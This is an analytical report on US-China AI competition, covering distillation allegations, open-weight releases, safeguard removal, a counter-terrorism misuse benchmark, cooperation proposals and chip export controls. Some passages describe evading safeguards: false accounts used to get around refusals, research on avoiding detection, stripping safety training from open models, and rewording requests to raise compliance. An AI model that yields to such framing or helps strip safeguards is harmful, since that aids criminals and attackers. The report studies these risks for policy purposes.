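On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency formally made the charge in a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They matched companies with the models each had allegedly copied, saying, for instance, that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. They also argued that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of data it had obtained this way. They did not go as far as accusing the Chinese state of directing the campaigns, writing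 only that these ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, since American companies' own reports disclose that they distil Chinese models. It also said that American firms impose unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions, and that the advisory lent these terms the authority of the security services. The ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but was ready to discuss the subject in the planned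 AI dialogue.

The charge of a double standard is partly fair. American developers build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026), and American laboratories face lawsuits over training data they never licensed. But using a model its owner has published under a permissive licence is different from opening thousands of false accounts to get around a refusal of service. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and did not address the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The six companies did not publicly rebut the allegations either.

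The two sides were a little closer in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard method but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitment.

### How much of the gap distillation explains

The same official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

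Published research supports American claims about the importance of distillation. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 as a deliberate effort to capture step-by-step reasoning, the ability that is most expensive to build and in which American laboratories have the clearest lead. Some of the papers deal with avoiding detection, which suggests that the researchers did not consider the practice normal.

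It is harder to show that distillation is the main cause. A student model cannot reproduce everything its teacher can do, and it still needs a great deal of compute. Chinese laboratories have also contributed methods of their own. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularizing large mixture-of-experts models, in which only the relevant parts of the model work on each word. DeepSeek did not invent this design, which leading American models now use too. Lawfare quotes DeepSeek's own estimate that its V4 trails the frontier by three to six months, but a company would lag behind whether it copied its rivals' answers or read their papers and bought fewer chips.

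To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without answers from American models. The companies that could run this experiment have little reason to publish the results. For now, it seems fair to call distillation "essential", but calling it "the main reason" is still an opinion.

The effect on non-state actors depends less on that dispute. A model trained on another model's answers gains some of its skill, but the original model's developer can't monitor the new model's users or close their accounts. The White House argued in April that this training, called distillation, can also strip out safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Distillation alone would benefit only the company that did it, but most of the six companies then publish the new model's weights. Anyone can then download part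 of an ability that an American company had offered only through its own service. Competition contributes to both distillation and publication, since without the race Chinese firms would have less need to catch up quickly and American firms would have less reason to shut them out.

### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model rather than an imitation. The race makes theft more tempting, because the more a government believes that a lead of a few months matters, the harder it will try to erase a rival's lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum estimate that American AI companies' security in 2025 was far below what it would take to keep out a determined state.

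Most of the public evidence of theft does not involve finished models. Axios reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Trade secrets can help a company build a model, but a gang could not use them to plan an attack.

A state that stole a frontier model would also want to keep it to itself, because publishing it would reveal the theft and give the model to everyone else. The theft would still create a second copy, guarded by people who had not paid to develop it, and criminals might then steal either copy. For non-state actors, theft between states is therefore a smaller and less direct source of models than open release, though a single serious leak could change that.

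### Cheap releases and weak safeguards

Low prices also put capable models into more hands, which helps almost everyone, including criminals. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's general index, but K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 about $4.81, by Luong's figures. After K3 came out, the technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, the last one or two percent of knowledge was not worth paying 10 to 20 times more.

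Safeguards cost money because staff have to test the model and watch for abuse, and they drive away customers because a cautious model sometimes refuses harmless requests. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said the leading American companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use, and called their success against misuse mixed. A company that fears losing a market will be tempted to put ease of use first.

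But it is hard to find direct evidence that rivalry between the US and China, rather than ordinary competition for customers, makes companies skimp on safety. Some cases also point the other way. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public during the race, and OpenAI limited access to one of its models for the same reason. Moonshot weakened its model's hacking ability. The theory that competition erodes safeguards is plausible, and the theoretical models described by Gan and others show how it would work, but the evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for open weights or distillation.

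### What terrorists can get from current models

Capable models help a terrorist only if they answer his questions and the answers are better than what he could find without them. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, tried to measure both in the 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark.

Its staff drew up 152 ways someone might misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The models came from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates and ranged from small to flagship. Each test was a single written request, with no follow-up if the model refused. The staff worded each request in three ways, giving an openly harmful purpose, no purpose, or an apparently innocent one. They graded nearly 2,500 answers for uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from using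 a model. To estimate it, they compared the model's answer with the results of automated web searches on the same subject.

Nearly a third of the answers gave meaningful uplift. The models refused 57% of requests outright and answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about subjects such as planning and operational security, which take up more of a terrorist group's time. Changing only the stated purpose of a request, from harmful to innocent, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

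Two of the 27 models were versions with their safety training already removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, excluding those two would lower the share of answers that were not outright refusals from 43% to about 39%. The average also depends on which models the testers chose, whereas a real user would pick the most helpful one. The test was also easy for the models to pass, because a real user would not give up after one refusal.

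Anthropic's Claude and the Emirati model Falcon3 did best on the benchmark, and China's MiniMax came close behind. These results give little support to a simple divide between safe American models and unsafe Chinese ones. Open models also did not consistently do worse than closed ones while their safeguards were in place. Unlike closed models, however, they can be altered by anyone who downloads them, and users have removed the safeguards of large open models within days of release. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how well K3's safeguards would withstand such attempts.

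Carrying out an attack takes more than a harmful answer from an AI model. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 different tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. It is alarming that people planning violence use these tools, but the count cannot show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI. Some surely would have gone ahead with a search engine.

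Sceptics among terrorism researchers expect AI to make terrorists more efficient rather than to transform what they can do. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Tech Against Terrorism accepts much of this but argues that a downloaded model without safeguards is also cheap and simple, and leaves no account for a company to notice or close. That seems right for small models but not for the largest ones, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs far more hardware than a person has at home. A criminal would have to rent the machines or find someone who offers the altered model as a service. Both are possible, but each involves other people who could talk to the police.

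### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The case for serious uplift is strongest in cyberattacks, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and the target software. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which wrote working exploits in Epoch AI's Firefox test. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks, security researchers had found it close to leading American models at discovering flaws, and hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to strip out its safety controls. These discussions show that criminals notice new open models, but not that they have used them in attacks.

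K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step attack, leaving the rest to the attacker. That may save a skilled criminal weeks of work but be useless to a beginner who can't finish the attack. This could change quickly, because the best closed models already completed about 28 steps in the same test, and open models trail closed ones on cybersecurity by some four to seven months.

Biological weapons could kill far more people, but the evidence that AI helps people make them is weaker. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution essay collection, warns that tools without adequate guardrails can guide a non-expert through getting materials and making a dangerous agent, and that design tools might help someone make a pathogen more contagious or deadly. Chan does not measure how much difference such help would make. In the terrorism benchmark, 15 of the 27 models produced at least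 one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information, and nine gave accurate material that someone could act on. That category is broad, however, and the clearest examples concerned explosives. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, but this is also evidence about safeguards rather than about whether anyone could succeed in a laboratory.

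Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the collection, argues that AI design tools add most to the biological danger when they are combined with weak oversight of laboratories, easy movement of materials across borders and practical know-how circulating online. If he is right, publishing another capable model adds less danger where laboratory oversight is strict than where it is weak, and governments can reduce the danger without changing or restricting the model, for example by screening people who order synthetic DNA.

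### Whether holding a model back works

Some people who accept these dangers still think that restricting models is the wrong response. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, cites Mythos as an example. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, achieved comparable results on the same code by running older open-weight models in parallel. Aisle compared its method to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". R Street concludes that a company can restrict access to a model but cannot stop others from gaining the same ability.

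The comparison probably makes the older models look more capable than they are, because searching code in which Mythos has already found flaws is easier than choosing where to look. Even so, on the lags measured in 2026, an ability that appears in a closed model reaches a downloadable one within about three to seven months. Withholding a model therefore delays attackers' access to similar tools by about that long. How much the delay helps depends on how many flaws defenders can find and repair in that time.

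R Street also argues that open models help defenders. Programmers have long found flaws in open-source software such as the Linux operating system because anyone could read it, and a hospital or small company that cannot get access to Mythos can still run an open model on its own code. This is true, and Moonshot makes the same argument. But a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get every customer to install it, while an attacker only has to find one machine that somebody forgot to update. Open models help both sides find flaws faster, but they do much less to help defenders get fixes installed.

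R Street's last argument is that when Washington makes American models harder to get or less reliable, foreign users turn to Chinese ones. The 18-day shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 gave some users reason to do so. Those who switch then depend on models that neither Washington nor any American company can monitor. Restricting only one country's models could therefore lose that country some customers without keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals. This is a strong argument against one country acting alone, but a weak one against the two countries acting together.

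### The common-threat argument

Thomas Friedman, a columnist at *The New York Times*, and Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former head of research and strategy, want the United States and China to cooperate against the misuse of AI. In his 2025 column *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman reasons that AI will soon be in nearly every product and that criminals are always early adopters. He therefore expects thieves, hackers and terrorists with powerful AI to destabilise both countries long before the two fight a war with each other. Nuclear arms control is only a partial guide, because a few governments owned the bombs, while private companies make AI and sell it to anyone.

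Mundie's remedy is to build a "trust adjudicator" into every AI system. It would check each action beforehand against the written laws of the country concerned and, where no law applied, against moral principles that most societies share. In a first, small experiment in teaching AI such principles, he and some colleagues have trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries. American and Chinese officials would develop the scheme in three working groups, on technology, law and diplomacy. Countries that wanted to trade with the two powers or connect to their systems would have to adopt it.

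The threat of losing trade might work on a company that exports cars or medical devices, but it would not work on a gang that can run a downloaded model on its own computers without the referee. The proposal is therefore weakest against the people whose misuse of AI is supposed to justify it, and Friedman acknowledges that it may be impossible to carry out.

The pair made a narrower argument in May 2026, after Anthropic had described what Mythos could do. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), Mundie explains that the two governments had long deterred each other in cyberspace. If China shut down American power grids, the United States could do the same to China. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter small groups in this way, because they have no power grid to lose. Since American and Chinese companies are the first to build systems like Mythos, Mundie wants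 the two countries to lead in controlling who gets them and in building defences. He compares the threat from small groups to the Soviet threat that brought Richard Nixon and Mao Zedong together in 1972.

The point about deterrence is good, and it does not depend on monitoring every device. The comparison with 1972 is less convincing, because neither Nixon nor Mao had to give up an advantage over the other to oppose Moscow. With AI, the threat comes from the two countries' own products, and reducing it may mean selling less, publishing less or telling a rival about one's weaknesses.

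### What American and Chinese experts propose

The Brookings collection shows how far American and Chinese experts can agree. It comes out of a Track II dialogue, in which the participants do not speak for their governments, that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019.

Chan proposes three measures. First, the two countries would agree on common safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on what models may produce about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. This would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a user who is refused by one country's models turns to the other's. Second, they would share information about people who try to misuse AI, such as what they asked for and how they behaved. Third, they would set up emergency channels. A terrorist group might make an attack on one country look like the work of the other, and officials would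 need a way to clear this up quickly. The incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 could serve this purpose.

The emergency channel is the easiest of these to accept, since neither side would give up any advantage. Sharing information is more delicate because a report on how a criminal misused a model also reveals what the model can do and what its developer failed to catch. The two countries have shared only limited information on terrorism, online crime and drugs, and a government that has just accused the other's companies of industrial-scale copying will be slow to send them examples of prompts that worked. Common guidelines would help most with models that companies run themselves. For open models, they could govern what a company publishes, but not how others modify it after release.

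O'Hanlon, an American defence scholar, supports the proposals but doubts that they are enough. Missiles and reactors are large and distinctive, but a biological laboratory or a computer looks much like any other, and governments have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks efforts against illicit use will succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of turning the technology on each other. He therefore urges Beijing and Taipei to find a way to live together that both can accept. That is a large condition to attach to AI safety guidelines. If he is right, cooperation against criminals will have to wait until the rivalry ends, but the record on terrorism and drugs suggests that limited cooperation can come sooner.

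Qi is more optimistic about cooperation, provided it meets three conditions. It should address specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or banks, without waiting for agreement on political values. It should begin with small steps, such as both countries adopting similar safeguards for chemical and biological questions, and build trust through practice. It must also not hold back development, especially in poorer countries, and Qi takes this to mean avoiding broad limits on the spread of AI.

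Zheng Lefeng doubts that the United States and China can keep capable AI from terrorists by themselves. The nuclear non-proliferation system kept bombs from terrorists by controlling rare materials, making each state responsible for the people and companies in its territory, and building a consensus among the great powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Once an AI model exists, using it requires no rare material that inspectors could count, and a user can always look for the least regulated supplier. Zheng therefore treats an American-Chinese understanding as a start, to be extended through regional forums and the United Nations. The terrorism benchmark offers some support for this view, since it included models from three other countries.

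Qi's third condition will be the hardest to agree on, even though the two governments hold similar positions. Beijing promotes open weights and Washington's plan supports them, so neither is likely to propose keeping the most capable models closed, although that would do more than common guidelines to keep them from criminals. Developers can instead remove some of a model's dangerous skills before publishing it, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, but that model kept most of its ability to write exploits.

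## Export controls and the trade relationship

The United States can try to restrain Chinese AI without China's consent by blocking sales to China of the chips that frontier models need. Successive administrations have done this since October 2022, and in June 2026 the Trump administration briefly used the same legal tool on two AI models. China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American factories need. The two governments now bargain over chips, minerals and tariffs at the same summits, so Washington finds it hard to treat chip controls purely as a security matter.

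### What the United States controls

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences for chips. Its authority extends to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia.

The controls began with a rule of 7 October 2022 on advanced chips, supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened it a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023 a Chinese company has needed a licence even for chips that it wants to use outside China, as BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In December 2024 BIS added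 more chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Together, the controls limit the chips China can buy and, by restricting machines and memory, the chips it can make.

The rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000.

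### How a licence works

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. BIS now considers each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, and the B200 exceeds both.

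The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers need. Its total shipments of that chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who will use the chips remotely, and the application must name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent laboratory in the United States then tests samples from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. H200s therefore travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them.

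*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

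### Why China has bought few H200s

The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet in July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Bessent attributes this to a "paucity of orders" from a country that wants to build its own chips. That description fits the Chinese government better than Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted the companies to run their models on Chinese processors. By early November, about 600,000 H200s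 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

Chinese companies clearly want more Nvidia chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with American export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

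On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping China its licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

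Nvidia's sales figure for the quarter is hard to reconcile with the stockpile in Hong Kong. At $25,000 each, the price of similar chips in one smuggling case, 600,000 H200s would cost $15 billion, about six times that figure. Either Nvidia has not yet counted much of the stock as sold or Reuters' sources overstated it.

### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia over the internet. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* noted in April 2026 that American rules generally permitted this. BIS filed a rule on 16 November, in force since 19 November, that is meant to stop it on a large scale.

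According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a seller to obtain a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. This threshold exempts small customers but covers anyone training a large model. Data centres that operate as a single unit are counted together, so an operator can't evade the rule by spreading a customer's work among them. The rule also applies if the owner starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Data centres that already do so on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain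 a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted, although American companies operating there can be exempt. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers to show that an advanced chip is not meant for data centres, so the controls will cover more advanced chips.

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows about the customer, so a Chinese company could avoid it by renting computing power through a firm with headquarters elsewhere. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from the restricted countries must identify their end users, and that one Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track the chips.

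The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Whichever account is right, Trump treated relations with Beijing as a legitimate reason to delay enforcement.

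The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. Treasury Secretary Bessent also runs much of the diplomacy with Beijing, so the official who wants a stable trade relationship now has a large say over chip policy.

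### Smuggling

Epoch AI's central estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, which would be about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of China's AI compute, to 1.6 million, or more than half.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch discounted claims that might be false, then scaled up the total by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gave a median estimate of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's unofficial chip market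 by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on educated guesses. For example, the assumed detection rate draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Customs records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips. These amounts are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate and are little help in estimating the total.

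Tighter controls make smuggling more profitable. In April 2025, Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Within about three months, smugglers had reportedly brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so the authorities there have little reason to stop the trade. Beijing could also add compute quickly by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so if Reuters' figure is right, releasing them would add nearly as much compute as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

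### How much China makes itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory that year and to get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

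Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of what Chinese chips can do now. It has as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% as much as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese industry is more confident. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some, which supports a weaker version of that claim. But a country can train a good model on its own chips and still have far too few of them to train many models or serve hundreds of millions of users.

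### The Mythos and Fable restrictions

The export controls on chips did not extend to AI models until June 2026. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes how that changed. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos to the public. Only members of Project Glasswing, which grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, could use it. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

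The US government became involved only after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards to block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days after the release, the government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable for all users for 18 days. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, but it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

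The order was aimed at foreigners, in allied countries as well as China, but it also cut off Americans. Nvidia can refuse a particular shipment, whereas a company that offers a model over the internet would have to establish who and where each user is. It is doubtful that restricting Fable bought any time, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it on a coding leaderboard about five weeks later. The case for restricting Mythos is stronger, because K3 was still far behind the best American models in simulated cyberattacks.

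Washington has since removed its only standing export category for models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also controlled some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule repealed most of it, including the category for weights. Any future restriction on a model will presumably need a new rule or another order to a single company.

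### Rare earths and the trade truce

China's strongest countermeasure is restricting exports of rare earths, 17 metals used in the powerful magnets of machines such as electric motors and missiles. China refines the great majority of the world's supply. In April 2025 it answered Trump's new tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and within weeks some foreign car makers had to pause production because they lacked magnets.

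Chips and minerals became directly linked that autumn. In late September, the US extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. In October, China announced much broader rare-earth controls, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but he and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month and agreed to suspend the newest measures for a year. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, suspended the ownership rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. The older chip controls stayed in place. About five weeks after the truce, Trump announced he would allow H200 sales.

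At their Washington summit in September 2026, the two leaders extended the truce by two months. It now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House was still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", so Beijing had not given up its leverage.

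The two governments also set up a Board of Trade after their May summit in Beijing. Through it, each country has proposed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from the other. The goods have no strategic importance. China would cut tariffs mainly on farm products, and the United States mainly on consumer products. The board first met on 13 November, by video. Officials can use it to make progress on soybeans or toys while they disagree about chips, but it cannot keep the two subjects separate. BIS filed the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and the rule took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen meeting was friendly but produced no trade agreement, leaving the tariff cuts and the future of the truce for a fourth meeting, in Miami in mid-December. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new chip curbs would test the détente.

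### Whether controls buy time and bargaining power

One argument that export controls work is that AI chips are scarce in China. The country has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, and Chinese buyers pay three times last year's price for a chip that is no longer Nvidia's best. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese output support his claim about Huawei.

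The best public Chinese model is only about three months behind, even though American companies have far more compute. This suggests that either compute matters less than many people thought or Chinese companies have found ways around the shortage. They have used smuggled and rented chips, distillation and more efficient designs. The lag might have been even shorter without export controls, but there is no way to check. The shortage may also limit how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run more than it limits their best model.

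Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concedes that controls delay competitors and impose costs, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. It cites the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year. This is a fair objection to the claim that controls will win the race, but a weaker one to the claim that they could gain a few months for safety research. Those months would help only if American companies slowed down.

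The evidence that export controls give Washington bargaining power is weaker. Washington relaxed its H200 policy after trade talks, but Beijing then declined to let most of the chips in. Relaxing a control gives Washington little leverage if Beijing does not want the chips. Beijing would probably value newer chips, memory or chipmaking machines more, but those are the products Washington least wants to sell.

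China's leverage also works faster. A factory without rare-earth magnets stops within weeks, while losing access to the best chips sets a country back gradually. A US president who wants a quick trade deal will therefore feel the pressure from rare earths first. The balance might shift in a long conflict, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain.

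### Whether controls make China self-sufficient

Critics reply that withholding chips forces China to build an industry that the United States will eventually be unable to control. A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, even if Huawei's chips are worse, and its money and engineers then help Huawei improve them. Nvidia lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 in China.

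The H200 episode was a rough test of the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, and the result was awkward for both camps. When Washington relaxed the rules, Beijing limited imports and steered companies towards Chinese processors. That suggests Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, as it had been doing for years before the AI boom. Critics of the controls can answer that China learned from the restrictions of 2022 and 2023 not to depend on a supplier that might cut it off again. If so, selling more H200s will not undo the damage.

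Chip controls on their own guarantee customers for Huawei, but controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many it can supply. China therefore seems serious about self-sufficiency but far from achieving it, though it could still do so in the 2030s. Huawei is betting on a new way of stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip with that design is not due until 2030.

### Whether controls make safety look like containment

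Controls may also undermine cooperation by persuading Beijing that Americans talk about AI safety in order to hold China back. Chinese officials can point out that American law denies China the best chips partly for the sake of AI leadership, and that the stated purpose of the January 2026 rule is to maintain "technological superiority". They can also point to Anthropic, which cited danger when it withheld Mythos, then helped organisations in 15 countries defend themselves against such models but included no Chinese organisations. Chinese officials could easily see all this as a single policy, even though American officials may see separate policies on security and safety.

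MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure on its open-weight models as a covert attempt to make China less competitive, and they advise American negotiators not to apply it. Despite its suspicion, China agreed to the incident channel in September, and according to Bessent, Xi agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions the same week the remote-access rule took effect. But these steps required China to give up little. The suspicion would matter more if Washington asked for limits on development, which could leave China permanently behind. Export controls are meant to keep China behind, and in Roussel and colleagues' model of the race, the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause.

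### Whether to trade controls for safety commitments

MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the safety talks. In their view, each country should adopt tests and safeguards because they serve its own interest, and the two should exchange methods without bargaining. They oppose offering China more powerful chips in return for Chinese limits on open-weight models. Keeping the issues separate also allows Americans who want tougher controls to support cooperation on safety.

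Chris McGuire wants tighter export controls to keep the largest possible US lead over China. He thinks these controls would not rule out cooperation on safety, and he also hopes for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI somewhat and American AI modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander think such agreements are too much to expect from a dialogue between countries that do not trust each other.

Keeping export controls out of AI talks makes sense for the modest exchange MacCarthy and Schonander propose, because neither country needs an extra incentive to learn how the other tests models for dangerous biological capabilities. It is less convincing for McGuire's more ambitious aim, which would require China, already short of compute, to give up its best chance of catching up. An appeal to China's own interest may not be enough to persuade it, and access to chips is one of the few things Washington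 could offer that might be worth the sacrifice.

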